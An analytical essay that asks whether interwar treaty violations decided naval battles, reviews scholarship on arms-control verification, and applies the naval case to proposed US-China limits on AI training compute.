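The *Bismarck*'s illegal tonnage explains little of its victory over the *Hood*. The two ships were about equally heavy. *The Atlantic Operation of the Bismarck-Prinz Eugen Battlegroup*, a German naval staff study, put the *Hood* at more than 42,000 tons, and the Washington treaty had let Britain keep it. But the *Hood* dated from the First World War and had poor protection against steeply falling shells. According to NavWeaps, it was also steaming almost straight at the Germans to shorten the range, which made it easier to hit and kept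 its rear turrets from firing at them. The *Bismarck*'s armour played no part in the duel, because the *Hood* fired at the *Prinz Eugen* throughout. A 35,000-ton German ship with the same guns and thinner armour could have won the same way.

The *Prince of Wales* hit the *Bismarck* three times before damage and faulty guns forced it to turn away. One shell wrecked a boat, and another went through the thinly protected bow and cut the ship off from more than 1,000 tons of fuel. The third struck below the main side armour, where the designer Heinrich Schlüter had wanted more protection, and the flooding reduced the *Bismarck*'s speed to 28 knots. The German admiral gave up his raid on merchant shipping and made for France. A ship about 5,000 tons lighter had ended the *Bismarck*'s mission, though the Germans had contributed by leaving Norway without filling their tanks.

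Two days later, fifteen Swordfish biplanes from the carrier *Ark Royal* attacked in a gale and scored two torpedo hits. One did little harm, but the other jammed the rudders, and the *Bismarck* could steer only towards its pursuers. The steering gear already had 150 millimetres of armour around it, so a few thousand more tons probably would not have saved the ship.

The *Bismarck*'s last battle is better evidence for the value of its extra weight. British ships fired 2,876 shells at it in an hour and a half, and perhaps 300 to 400 hit. Its thick armour kept out most of the heavy shells, and the ship stayed afloat. But the shelling had silenced the forward turrets and the main fire-control position within about 45 minutes, and by then the executive officer had ordered the crew to sink the ship. The armour did much less to keep the *Bismarck* fighting than to keep it afloat.

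### Matapan

Italy lost three Zara-class cruisers off Cape Matapan in southern Greece in March 1941. *Battle of Matapan* (Cunningham, 1947), the British commander's published despatch, describes a battle decided by aircraft and radar.

On the morning of 28 March the battleship *Vittorio Veneto* was chasing four British cruisers, its 15-inch shells falling around them, when torpedo bombers from the carrier *Formidable* made it turn for home. The Past's *Cape Matapan* puts the battleship's speed at 30 knots, about six knots faster than the British battleships. A torpedo slowed it that afternoon, but it recovered and escaped. Its excess tonnage probably helped, because a ship built within the treaty limits would have had to give up some speed or protection. Cunningham attributed the escape to his cruisers' and destroyers' failure to find the ship in the dark.

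At dusk another torpedo plane stopped the cruiser *Pola*. The Italian admiral sent its sister ships *Zara* and *Fiume* back to help, unaware that three British battleships were nearby. British radar picked up the motionless *Pola*, and as Cunningham approached it his lookouts saw the other two cruisers, with their guns still pointing fore and aft. The battleships opened fire at about 4,000 yards, and five of the six 15-inch shells in the *Warspite*'s first broadside hit. The shooting lasted seven minutes. The *Fiume* sank late that evening, and destroyers finished off the *Zara* and *Pola* during the night.

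The Zaras' illegal weight had gone largely into 150 millimetres of side armour. At that range a 15-inch shell could go through more than twice that thickness, so armour half as thick would have made no difference.

The Zaras' extra armour could well have decided which side withdrew from a daylight fight between cruisers. Cunningham wrote that the ships had "always been a source of anxiety" because his own cruisers had weaker guns and armour. He still listed the Zaras as 10,000-ton ships, so he feared their armour without knowing that Italy had exceeded the treaty limit to fit it.

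A history of the battle on the website Regia Marina attributes the defeat to planning errors, poor cooperation with the air force, a doctrine left over from 1916, and the lack of radar and carriers. Italian scientists understood the principle of radar in the 1930s, and Italy built no carriers although the Washington treaty allowed it 60,000 tons of them. The armour for which Italy broke a treaty limit did not save its cruisers, and carriers helped to defeat them.

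### Savo Island

Early on 9 August 1942, a Japanese squadron surprised the Allied warships guarding the American landing on Guadalcanal. It fatally damaged four heavy cruisers and lost no ship in the battle. Of the five Japanese heavy cruisers, only the flagship *Chōkai* belonged to a class that had exceeded the 10,000-ton limit. The other four were smaller, and *Defeat at Savo Island* (Cox, 2017) counts them among the oldest cruisers in the Japanese navy.

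Bates and Innis (1950), two officers at the US Naval War College, compared the forces in *The Battle of Savo Island August 9th, 1942 Strategical and Tactical Analysis*. They counted 44 eight-inch guns for the Allies and 34 for the Japanese, and rated the Allied cruisers about 14 per cent higher in "life", or resistance to damage. They concluded that the Allies had material superiority and the Japanese had "morale and tactical superiority".

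Much of that tactical superiority came from training. The Japanese navy picked lookouts for their night vision, gave them excellent optics and practised night attacks despite the danger. The US Navy had cut back realistic night exercises after seven destroyers ran aground in 1923. At Savo, the *Chōkai*'s lookouts saw the destroyer *Blue* from four or five miles away. The *Blue* had radar but did not detect the eight Japanese ships as they passed. Floatplanes then dropped flares behind the Allied cruisers, and the Japanese ships held their gunfire until they had launched their torpedoes.

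The Allies also made mistakes that had nothing to do with Japanese quality. They had split their cruisers into separate groups, and the admiral in command had taken his flagship to a meeting without telling everyone that he would not return that night. Only one of the five heavy cruiser captains was awake after midnight. A less skilled squadron might also have done well against them.

### The Type 93 torpedo

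Torpedoes of the period normally burned their fuel in compressed air. Nearly four fifths of air is nitrogen, which does not help the fuel burn, takes up most of the tank, and leaves a trail of bubbles that reveals the torpedo. The Type 93 carried oxygen instead of air, so a tank of the same size and pressure held almost five times as much oxygen. The engine burned kerosene in the oxygen, with water added to cool the flame and make steam, and the hot mixture drove the pistons. The exhaust was mostly steam, which condenses in the sea, and carbon dioxide, which dissolves in it, so the wake was faint.

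Compressed oxygen explodes easily, which made it difficult to use in torpedoes. Britain and the United States had both experimented with it and largely given up. Japan began its own experiments in 1924 and, after failures and several accidental explosions, had a working torpedo by 1935. The Tides of History (2019) gives its warhead as 1,078 pounds and its range as 21,900 yards at 48 to 50 knots, or twice that at a lower speed.

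The treaties limited tonnage and gun calibre, and the Type 93 hardly affected either. Each torpedo weighed 5,940 pounds, so sixteen of them came to about 42 tons, or 0.4 per cent of a 10,000-ton cruiser. Using oxygen instead of air added almost nothing to that weight. An inspector in a Japanese dockyard could have weighed the ship and counted its tubes without learning that the torpedoes would carry oxygen, which even most of the crew did not know. Negotiators could have capped the diameter of torpedoes at 21 inches, which would have ruled out the 24-inch Type 93. But Japan also built a smaller oxygen torpedo for submarines, so that limit would not have prevented the more important advance, the use of oxygen.

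Intelligence revealed more about Japan's oxygen torpedo than any count could have. Cox (2017) recounts in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* that an informant described the weapon to the American naval attaché in Tokyo in 1940. The US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance rejected the report because it did not believe that Japan could be ahead and thought oxygen too dangerous to use.

Cox credits the Type 93 with sinking seven American cruisers and nine destroyers. That count is probably slightly too high. The list includes the *Astoria*, but Cox's account of Savo mentions only shell hits on that ship. It also includes the *Quincy*, which in the same account took two torpedoes from the light cruiser *Tenryū*. Bates and Innis list only 21-inch tubes on the *Tenryū*, too small for the Type 93.

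Japanese torpedoes also hit less often than planned. The plan for a decisive night battle assumed that about 15 per cent would hit, but NavWeaps found an average of 6.7 per cent across 21 surface actions of the Pacific war. The rate was 13 per cent at Savo, where the range was short. In the Java Sea, the Japanese fired about 164 torpedoes, many from long range, and scored three hits. At the average rate, an opening salvo of 130 would have scored about nine hits on the American battle line instead of the planned twenty. These figures suggest that the torpedo's speed was more useful than its long range.

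### The *Yamato*

The *Yamato*, which Japan lawfully built at 80 per cent above the old maximum tonnage, provides little evidence that extra tonnage decided battles. Its 18.1-inch guns fired at enemy ships in only one battle, off Samar in the Philippines in October 1944.

In April 1945 Japan sent the *Yamato* towards Okinawa with orders to draw American carriers into the open and then run aground to serve as a gun battery. American codebreakers had intercepted the order for the operation on 26 March, and submarine crews saw the ship leave. Carrier aircraft sank it on 7 April with about eleven torpedoes and six bombs, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Okinawa Highlights*.

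The *Yamato*'s size surely helped it absorb that much damage. But extra toughness helps only if it lets a ship hurt the enemy or get away, and the *Yamato* could not reach the carriers whose aircraft were attacking it. Bombs alone rarely sank large Japanese warships. Cox credits improved American torpedoes, which no treaty had limited either, with sinking both the *Yamato* and its sister ship *Musashi*.

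### Illegal tonnage against uncounted quality

In all these battles, something the treaties did not limit mattered more than excess tonnage. Aircraft crippled the *Bismarck*, sank the *Yamato* and stopped the *Pola*, which Cunningham then found by radar. The Japanese won at Savo through training and torpedoes.

This comparison is somewhat biased against tonnage, though. The treaties limited only a few features of ships, so "everything they did not limit" covers most of what can decide a battle. They also kept most of the overweight ships within 10 or 20 per cent of the limit. Differences that small were unlikely to be the main factor, but they might have been much larger without the treaties. The advantages that the treaties did not limit also did not always favour the states that cheated, since only Britain had radar and a carrier at Matapan.

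The excess tonnage also helped Japan carry weapons that the treaties did not limit. The US Navy had given up torpedo tubes on its cruisers to save weight, while the Japanese naval staff added tubes to the Myōkō class knowing that this would break the limit. In the Java Sea in February 1942, two ships of that class, the *Nachi* and *Haguro*, sank the Dutch cruisers *De Ruyter* and *Java* with Type 93 torpedoes. This is perhaps the clearest case of a violation contributing to a victory, though the violation deserves only part of the credit, because Japan could have put the torpedoes on destroyers or on lawful cruisers with fewer guns.

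The torpedoes also endangered the ships carrying them, as the designer Hiraga had warned. After the Battle of Midway, the cruiser *Mogami* survived heavy bombing after its crew threw its torpedoes overboard, while its sister ship *Mikuma* still had its own aboard and sank after they exploded.

The best argument that the illegal tonnage mattered concerns ships that were not in these battles. NavWeaps reports that the Royal Navy thought none of its King George V-class battleships could beat the *Bismarck* or its sister ship *Tirpitz* alone, so it planned to use them in teams. A small advantage can therefore have a large effect. If one German battleship is 10 per cent better than one British battleship, the British must send a whole second ship to make up the difference.

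The hunt for the *Bismarck* drew in seven British battleships and battlecruisers and two carriers. The German naval staff had wanted to disperse British forces in this way. The *Tirpitz* later spent most of its career in Norwegian fjords, where it kept British heavy ships waiting in case it sailed. In July 1942 the Admiralty feared that it had sailed and ordered an Arctic convoy, PQ 17, to scatter. Submarines and aircraft then sank about two dozen of the merchant ships.

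It is doubtful how much of this was due to the extra 7,000 tons. The British did not know about the excess, so it cannot have alarmed them in itself. They did know about the 15-inch guns and the high speed, which the extra weight let Germany combine with thick armour. But a German battleship within the 35,000-ton limit would also have tied down more than one opponent, since admirals do not want to fight at even odds with convoys at stake. The smaller *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau*, which were under the limit, had already raided the Atlantic convoys early in 1941. The violation probably added to a threat that would have existed anyway.

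### Short wars and long ones

The Pacific war lasted long enough for American industry to decide it. Japan's twelve overweight treaty cruisers exceeded their limits by 13,000 to 14,000 tons in all, roughly the weight of one new American Baltimore-class heavy cruiser. The United States completed more than ten of those before Japan surrendered. No plausible amount of hidden weight would have changed the war's outcome against production on that scale.

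Japan's uncounted advantages did not last either. Kuehn (2023), in *Lying to Ourselves*, argues that the Japanese navy had built and trained a fleet for a short war. Its carrier pilots were superb, but their training was so demanding that replacements came slowly, and by the end of 1942 many of the veterans were dead. The navy's lead in night fighting lasted somewhat longer. American destroyers did not carry out a successful surprise torpedo attack at night until Vella Gulf in August 1943, a year after Savo.

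A year matters more in a short war than in a long one. Admiral Yamamoto, who commanded the Japanese fleet, told the prime minister in 1940 that he could promise a tough fight for six months but had no confidence in a war of two or three years. In a war that ended within six months, the United States would have had no time to retrain its crews or replace its losses. Extra armour would also have been worth more, because the enemy would have had no time to build anything to counter it.

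Even after those six months, the American margin at sea was thin for a while. Japanese submarines put the carrier *Saratoga* out of action at the end of August 1942 and sank the *Wasp* in mid-September. That left the United States with two other carriers in the Pacific, and one, the *Enterprise*, was under repair. The first carrier of the new American building programme, the *Essex*, did not enter service until 31 December.

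## Comparative studies: why scholars disagree about the lessons

Some scholars think the naval treaties let dictatorships arm while democracies kept their word. Others think the treaties limited a competition that elected governments did not want to pay for anyway. The two sides agree on most of the facts and disagree mainly about what would have happened without the treaties, which cannot be settled from archives.

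### The 1968 study

In their 1968 study for the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Richard Dean Burns and Donald Urquidi compared the naval treaties with other arms agreements signed between the wars. They warned that these pacts could supply "historical precedent for nearly any sophisticated argument", and their own findings on American rearmament can be used both for and against the treaties. Defenders can cite their view that the American fleet in the Pacific was weak because America had failed to build, and that the gap might have been much wider if the treaties had not limited Japan. Critics can cite their finding that American opinion had become so attached to naval reduction that Roosevelt could not threaten Japan with a building race at the London conference of 1935–36.

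Burns and Urquidi argued that even the most frequently violated agreements, such as Versailles, did not suddenly upset the balance of power. That argument holds up better than their belief that the naval powers had kept their word, since the hidden tonnage was small compared with what American shipyards could add.

Suspicion itself did harm. French intelligence repeatedly overestimated German violations in the 1920s, which made France less willing to revise the Treaty of Versailles. American officers' mistaken suspicions about Japan's mandated islands helped convince them that Japan would not honour any treaty. In both cases, inspectors might have helped by showing that a feared violation was small or had not happened.

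The study also covers two naval agreements that outlasted the Washington system and had even simpler rules. Turkey and Greece in 1930, and Turkey and the Soviet Union in 1931, promised each other six months' notice before ordering or laying down a warship. Neither agreement set ratios or created a control agency. The Soviet Union ended its agreement in 1945. Burns and Urquidi argue that its ambition had come to outweigh its interest in saving money, and they explain Japan's departure from the Washington system in the same way.

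### The case against the treaties

The most recent full statement of the critical view is *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026). Dodge argues that the United States follows treaties to the letter, and often holds back further to respect their "spirit", while hostile dictatorships ignore treaties that become inconvenient. In her view, elected leaders play violations down because they do not like telling voters that a treaty has made them less safe. Her interwar evidence is that Germany violated Versailles from the day it was signed, and that Japan and Germany then built well over the permitted tonnage with very few consequences.

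The part about consequences is well supported. Coolidge's refusal in 1925 to raise the guns of American battleships also illustrates the restraint she describes, whether or not the treaty allowed the change. The division between democracies and dictatorships fits the evidence less well. Germany was a democracy for most of the years in which it evaded Versailles, and Japan had party cabinets when its navy began building the overweight Myōkō-class cruisers. France openly exceeded its battleship allowance, and the United States relied on a doubtful reading of the treaty to justify two oversized carriers. The worst offenders wanted to overturn the existing order, but not all of them were dictatorships when their violations began.

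*Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) makes a different case, which does not depend on cheating. The National Institute for Public Policy published both this work and Dodge's. Costlow's five lessons, with some of his evidence, follow.

- Arms control mostly ratifies decisions that governments have already made. In 1919 Britain told its armed forces to plan on the assumption that there would be no great war for ten years. Katō, the Japanese navy minister, wanted to scrap his own building plan because Japan could not afford it.
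- The capacity to build weapons matters as well as the weapons a state already has. Japan's naval leaders gave up their demand for 70 per cent because they knew they would lose a race.
- Agreements do not usually improve relations between hostile powers. Around the time of the Washington treaty, Japan stopped describing the United States as a "hypothetical" enemy and began to call it an "inevitable" one.
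- Limits on one weapon push competition into others, as happened with cruisers, destroyers and submarines.
- Agreements can discourage rearmament that they do not forbid. Congress was reluctant to pay for ships that the next treaty might limit or scrap, and the British Admiralty found it inexpedient to ask for more carriers.

The first and last lessons conflict. If the treaties only recorded decisions governments had already made, they cannot also deserve much blame for the small fleets that followed. Costlow could answer that an agreement may at first reflect politics and then outlive the conditions that produced it. That is roughly the view of the naval historian John Maurer, whom he quotes. Maurer blames British and American leaders for trying to preserve the system in the 1930s instead of taking its collapse as a signal to rearm. His criticism concerns what governments did after the system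 had begun to fail, so one can accept it and still think the 1922 treaty was sensible.

### The replies

Michael Krepon, who co-founded the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, answered the critics in Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012). He quotes Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation in 1930 and became secretary of war in 1940. Stimson wrote that "Congress and the President, supported by the public", and not the treaty, had prevented the building of warships. Stimson was defending his own work, but American building plans support his claim. In 1936, when the tonnage limits were about to expire, the United States planned to reach treaty strength only in 1942.

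This reply is strong for American cruisers and destroyers, because a cap cannot directly stop a navy that is well below it. It is weaker for battleships, because the treaties did forbid the United States to start any before 1937. But even for battleships, Congress had turned against the existing programme before the Washington conference met. Krepon reports that the United States gave up 771,000 tons of capital ships under the treaty, against 591,000 for Britain and 415,000 for Japan. The American total included ships that Congress might never have paid to finish, so it may overstate the sacrifice.

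Congress's delay after the limits lapsed also supports Krepon. No treaty capped the total size of the American fleet after 1936, yet Congress waited until May 1938 to authorise a fleet larger than the treaties had allowed. Costlow's point about expectations is most convincing for the 1920s, when the powers had just scrapped unfinished ships and might well have done so again. By 1937 Japan had left the treaty system, and members of Congress had little reason to expect another agreement on totals.

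The limits probably restrained even the states that broke them, because a false declaration has to be believable. A navy that declares a ship at 10,000 tons can hide 1,000 or 2,000 more, but would have trouble hiding 8,000. The cruisers Japan built while the limits bound it were far less oversized than the battleships it built after they no longer applied, though the comparison is rough because the ships were of different types.

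Other historians stress how hard it was to conceal a whole ship. Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) cites Emily Goldman's *Sunken Treaties* (1994) for the view that espionage and press reports were enough to monitor limits on capital ships. It also cites Maiolo's point that these ships took years to build, which left plenty of time to notice them.

Both camps accept that political change in Japan and Germany destroyed the system. Dodge follows the strategist Colin Gray, who held that the hostility that makes arms control desirable also makes it fail. The Washington treaty is at least a partial counterexample, since Japan and the United States were already planning for war with each other when they signed it. Coe and Vaynman credit the naval treaties with cutting spending on large warships for more than a decade. Whether those savings were worthwhile depends on how much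 the treaties later delayed rearmament, and the American building record suggests that the delay had mostly other causes.

### Why monitoring can prevent a deal

Coe and Vaynman ask more generally why rivals seldom agree to limit their arms. When two rivals both arm, they often end up about where they began but poorer, so they should be able to agree on limits and share the savings. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain why they seldom do, because a state can let the other side inspect its forces. But an officer who visits a base to check for banned weapons also learns how to attack it. A deal therefore needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side would do better to exploit what it has learned by attacking or building up its own forces.

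In the model, one state can arm in secret and the other tries to detect it. For each short period, let

- λ be the chance that secret building succeeds,
- k be its cost,
- G be what the cheater gains from success, compared with being caught and punished,
- S be the total benefit that the deal creates, which is also the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance,
- τ be the chance of detecting building that has not yet succeeded.

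If one leaves out the discount on future payoffs, a large enough reward can deter cheating when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

The right-hand side is the expected profit from a period of cheating, and the left-hand side is the expected loss. The cheater forfeits the reward if its building succeeds, because the model assumes that everyone then sees the new weapons, or if the other side detects the building before it succeeds.

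The table gives the lowest chance of detection that would be enough, using invented values of 10 for S and 1 for k.

| Gain from successful cheating (G) | Chance of success per period (λ) | Detection needed per period (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 per cent | 33 per cent |
| 80 | 10 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 80 | 2 per cent | 4 per cent |

Higher stakes call for closer monitoring, as the first two rows show. In Coe and Vaynman's example, a state limited to a hundred nuclear weapons needs less watching than one limited to none, because a few hidden weapons change the balance more when the limit is zero. But slow building can more than make up for high stakes, as in the third row. A battleship took about four years to build, so even a modest chance of discovery each month would probably expose the builder before the ship was ready.

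When a state's own intelligence can detect enough, the two sides can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, without inspections. Otherwise they need an open deal, in which the arming state co-operates with monitoring. In the model, if inspections revealed nothing else of military value, some open deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a victim of cheating would be no worse off than if there had been no deal. High stakes therefore rule out agreement only when the monitoring they require would expose too much.

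Coe and Vaynman classify the naval treaties as closed deals. In 1932 the Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or checking the size of their guns. It accepted that small excesses in tonnage might escape notice, but expected to detect large ones easily. For the American side, they cite Kaufman's *Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era* (1990), which found that American officials regarded capital ships as easy to count and hard to hide.

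Armies and air forces were different from navies, because conscripts could quickly become soldiers and airliners could become bombers. France insisted that any limits on them include inspections. Britain refused, and no agreement followed. The Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its war stocks had fallen. In 1933 ministers worried that France would then see that Britain's promise to defend it against Germany was worth little. According to Kaufman, American officials also expected to lose more than they gained from inspections, partly because Japan might learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

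Coe and Vaynman's argument explains well why the powers limited ships and left aircraft and armies alone, but it explains the cheating less well. Their evidence on detection is mostly about what officials expected between 1921 and 1933, and the later intelligence record was worse. The assumption that successful cheating becomes obvious also fails for hidden weight, since Britain sank the *Bismarck* without learning its true weight. Detection also didn't reliably lead to punishment, which was Iklé's complaint.

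The label "closed" is also a little too strong. The naval treaties had no inspectors, but they required governments to report on some of their new ships, and Coe and Vaynman count voluntary reports as a form of co-operative monitoring.

### How a battleship differs from a merchant ship

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, use two variables to explain which kinds of technology create this problem. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on physical features, how the two versions are developed and deployed, and how quickly an owner could convert one into the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which depends on how many tasks it serves and how cheap it is to adopt. Technologies that are hard to distinguish need closer monitoring, and high integration makes monitoring riskier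 because inspectors are more likely to see other things worth knowing.

They applied this to 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Some appear more than once because the technology changed.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish from civilian versions | Long-range missiles after about 1970. Agreements with various kinds of verification. | Warships, aircraft and armoured vehicles. Agreements with no inspections, or restricted ones. |
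| Hard to distinguish from civilian versions | Nuclear technology. Agreements with intrusive inspections. | Anti-satellite and cyber weapons. Almost no agreements. |

Warships had heavy guns, armour and powerful engines, and yards often built them by special methods, so nobody was likely to mistake a battleship for a freighter. But navies and commerce both relied on ships of all kinds, and an inspector who came to check a battleship might have seen a new submarine or a commercial rival's building methods on the next slipway. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect states to limit warships and monitor them through their own intelligence, as states did in 1922 and 1930.

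They go too far in claiming that these features also helped intelligence services verify whether warships met the treaty limits. Britain had to tell a 35,000-ton battleship from a 42,000-ton one, which is harder than telling a battleship from a freighter. Both battleships had guns and armour, so those features didn't help. Their first variable explains why nobody could build an undeclared battleship disguised as a liner, but it explains little about excess weight in a declared one.

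### Oversight in 128 agreements

In September 2026, Wan, Tefera and colleagues at Uppsala University reported in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* that nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight. They used the Alva Myrdal Centre's database to sort 128 agreements, from 1817 to 2021, into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body has the right to check what states do. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody checks. At the third, states can raise concerns with one another but have no binding procedure. The lowest level, which has none of these, contains the most agreements.

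By these definitions, the main naval treaties seem to belong at the second level, because they required reports. They had more oversight than a large share of all agreements, so their lack of inspectors looks less unusual.

Wan and colleagues' percentage needs some care because it gives minor and major agreements equal weight and came from a two-day research event. They also place the SALT agreements among those that built up independent inspection, although the superpowers verified SALT I with their own satellites. The trend they find is still striking, with 17 new agreements that included independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

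Some scholars conclude that strong verification requires adversaries to trust each other when both are highly vulnerable, and that the most durable arrangements arose when states had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to detect it. The naval powers had a great deal to lose, but they thought they had another way to detect cheating.

### Do states without assured retaliation demand stricter verification?

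None of these studies shows that they do. The nearest attempt is by the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which used a composite score of verification intensity for 31 agreements to study a different question, whether more dangerous weapons get stronger verification. Nuclear weapons are the most dangerous kind and also give some states assured retaliation, so a comparison by weapon cannot separate the effect of danger from the effect of being able to strike back.

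Coe and Vaynman's model suggests that states without assured retaliation should need more monitoring, because a rival gains more from cheating if it could win a war outright by doing so. This is an inference, since they do not discuss assured retaliation as a separate variable. The best interwar support for it is France, which had a dangerous neighbour and no retaliatory force, and demanded inspections. France got them at Versailles, but not in the later talks on armies and aircraft.

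The French case also shows why a list of signed agreements is poor evidence on this question. If a vulnerable state insists on inspections and its rival refuses, they may never sign a treaty. Signed treaties will therefore tend to be ones that worried governments could accept without inspectors. This may partly explain why the naval treaties combined such high stakes with such weak verification.

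Slow building and visible shipyards are the best-documented reasons why the naval powers did without inspectors. Officials in Britain, France and the United States all said that nobody could build a capital ship in secret. They had thought much less about how to check the weight of a declared ship, and the Admiralty was too confident that it could detect a large excess.

Fear of exposure is also well documented, though mainly for Britain in 1932 and 1933, when the subject was general disarmament. Kaufman's evidence suggests that American officials had privately considered inspection and disliked it, so the silence about it at the naval talks may not have been an oversight.

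A lack of assured retaliation may also have made inspection harder to accept. A state whose deterrent is on hidden submarines can show inspectors its land-based missiles without putting the submarines at risk. The United States had no such reserve in the Philippines, where an inspector's report could have helped Japan plan an invasion. If that reasoning is right, the same weakness made monitoring both more necessary and more dangerous to accept. This too is an inference from the model, and no one has tested it against a set of cases.

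The stakes may also have looked lower in 1922 than they do in hindsight. Britain was assuming ten years without a major war, so it had little reason to press for inspectors. Japan was already leaving the treaties by the time it looked more dangerous.

Vaynman's explanation in *Enemies in Agreement* depends less on stakes. Drawing on about 225 agreements since 1713, Vaynman argues that states become more likely to sign when political upheaval in a rival makes them less sure of its intentions. States that had expected co-operation hedge with a formal agreement and light reporting, while those that had expected cheating risk an agreement only with intrusive monitoring. The light reporting rules of 1922 look like hedging, but that would mean the naval powers broadly expected one another to comply, which is hard to reconcile with Japan's talk of an inevitable war.

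The Cold War record does not fit the expectation that vulnerable states get the strictest rules. The superpowers accepted inspectors at missile sites under the INF Treaty of 1987 even though they had assured retaliation, while the more vulnerable naval powers never let inspectors into their dockyards. A secure deterrent may have made openness less risky, but mobile missiles were also much harder to watch from outside than battleships on a slipway. Coe and Vaynman add that the INF negotiators had found less revealing ways to inspect, including a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without exposing the design of the permitted ones.

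## Argument by analogy: what the naval case implies for limits on AI

Writers on AI policy cite the interwar treaties both for and against an agreement between the United States and China to limit the AI models they train. Opponents point to Japan's withdrawal. Supporters point to the caps and the declared lists of ships, which show that rival powers have accepted numerical limits before. Both sides say little about the ships that exceeded the treaties' tonnage limits, although these bear most directly on cheating.

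### The case against signing

The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, a think-tank commentary written a week before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, makes the main argument from Japan's exit. It recommends that the United States talk to China about AI but sign no binding agreements, because such agreements fail in two ways. A party can leave openly, as Japan did, and build what it likes while its former partners hold back, or it can stay in and cheat secretly, as the Soviet Union did under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. R Street thinks an AI agreement would be prone to both failures, since nobody can tell what a model can do by counting its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It concludes that AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage".

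Japan's exit was less one-sided than this account suggests. When Japan left, the caps on total tonnage lapsed for everyone, so the United States could have built as many ships as Congress would pay for. The remaining parties also raised the cap on individual ships about eighteen months later. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American and British leaders did not sound the alarm when the 1936 conference failed because they were convinced they would win any race that followed. They did win the race, but Japan attacked before most of the American ships were ready.

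Leaving the treaties therefore helped Japan for a few years at most, and did so largely because the United States had not built up to the treaty limits. R Street could reply that a few years would be more than enough in AI. That is a serious argument, but it depends on how fast AI progresses, and the naval record does little to support it.

R Street also leaves out the cheating under the naval treaties. 19FortyFive, a defence news site, notes that Japan relied on secrecy and the lack of verification to build ships slightly over the limits. This supports R Street's view that states cheat where they can hide it. It also suggests that a poorly verified limit can still keep violations fairly small, since most of the illegal ships were 10 to 20 per cent over. The Soviet biological weapons programme, by contrast, broke a total ban on a huge scale.

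The remark overstates how good a measure tonnage was, since negotiators chose it mainly because they could define it. Training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, is a similar measure for AI that R Street does not discuss. It may well be a worse guide to capability than tonnage was to fighting strength, because the relationship between compute and capability changes every year, but governments could define and count it.

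Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, draw on Germany instead. They expect China to sign limits and ignore them while American law enforces them at home, and they see the same pattern in Germany's conduct under Versailles. But Allied inspectors in Germany measured violations quite accurately, and the Allies then tolerated them. The German case is therefore better evidence about weak responses to violations than about weak verification.

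Dodge and Hochberg also argue that no one could verify limits on AI, because the same model can write a legal brief and then draft a phishing campaign with no change that an inspector could see. (A footnote discloses that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, largely wrote the section that contains this argument.) The argument is sound for limits on how people use a model, but much weaker for limits on training new ones, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity.

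### Proposals to limit training compute

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation which holds that superhuman AI built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft of a treaty that the United States and China would lead. It would ban any training run of more than 10^24 calculations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could visit. States would have 120 days to list these clusters and would update the list at least every 90 days.

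Scher and colleagues cite the Washington treaty twice, once as a precedent for caps below existing levels, because the naval powers had to scrap ships, and once as a precedent for declared inventories, because the treaty listed capital ships and required notice of replacements. Both points are accurate, but they concern what states agreed to, not whether anyone could check it. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher says only that such precedents show states have done similar things to some extent, not that an AI treaty would be easy.

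The draft goes much further than the naval treaties on inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each monitored run in writing, at the site. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, signatories could also request inspections at short notice. A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and help the others ensure it did not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence. Japan had to give two years' notice, and it designed the *Yamato* during that time. Under a rule like MIRI's, it would have had to give up shipyards or gun factories before it left. Japan would hardly have signed such a clause, and a government that thinks a treaty endangers it might ignore the clause.

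MIRI concentrates on training because a finished model is hard to contain. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a weaker bargain meant to avoid surprise, in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them but accept no cap on capability. Daley argues that detecting a forbidden run after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Britain learned the *Bismarck*'s true weight only after the war, when the ship had already been sunk. A copied model cannot be eliminated the same way, because destroying one copy leaves the others.

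Daley does not think engineers can decide how much uncertainty is acceptable. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Each figure was a political judgement about how much doubt the government could accept (its verification tolerance), not a finding from seismology.

### Battleships and training runs

| | Interwar warships | Frontier AI models |
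|---|---|---|
| Unit counted | Tons of standard displacement | Calculations used in training |
| Visible from outside | The ship and its guns, but not its weight | Large data centres, but not what their chips compute |
| Time to build | About four years for a battleship | Days to years for a run of 10^24 calculations, depending on the number of chips |
| Time to respond | Four years for a new ship, plus political delay | Short for a state that has kept its chips, longer if it must first buy or build them |
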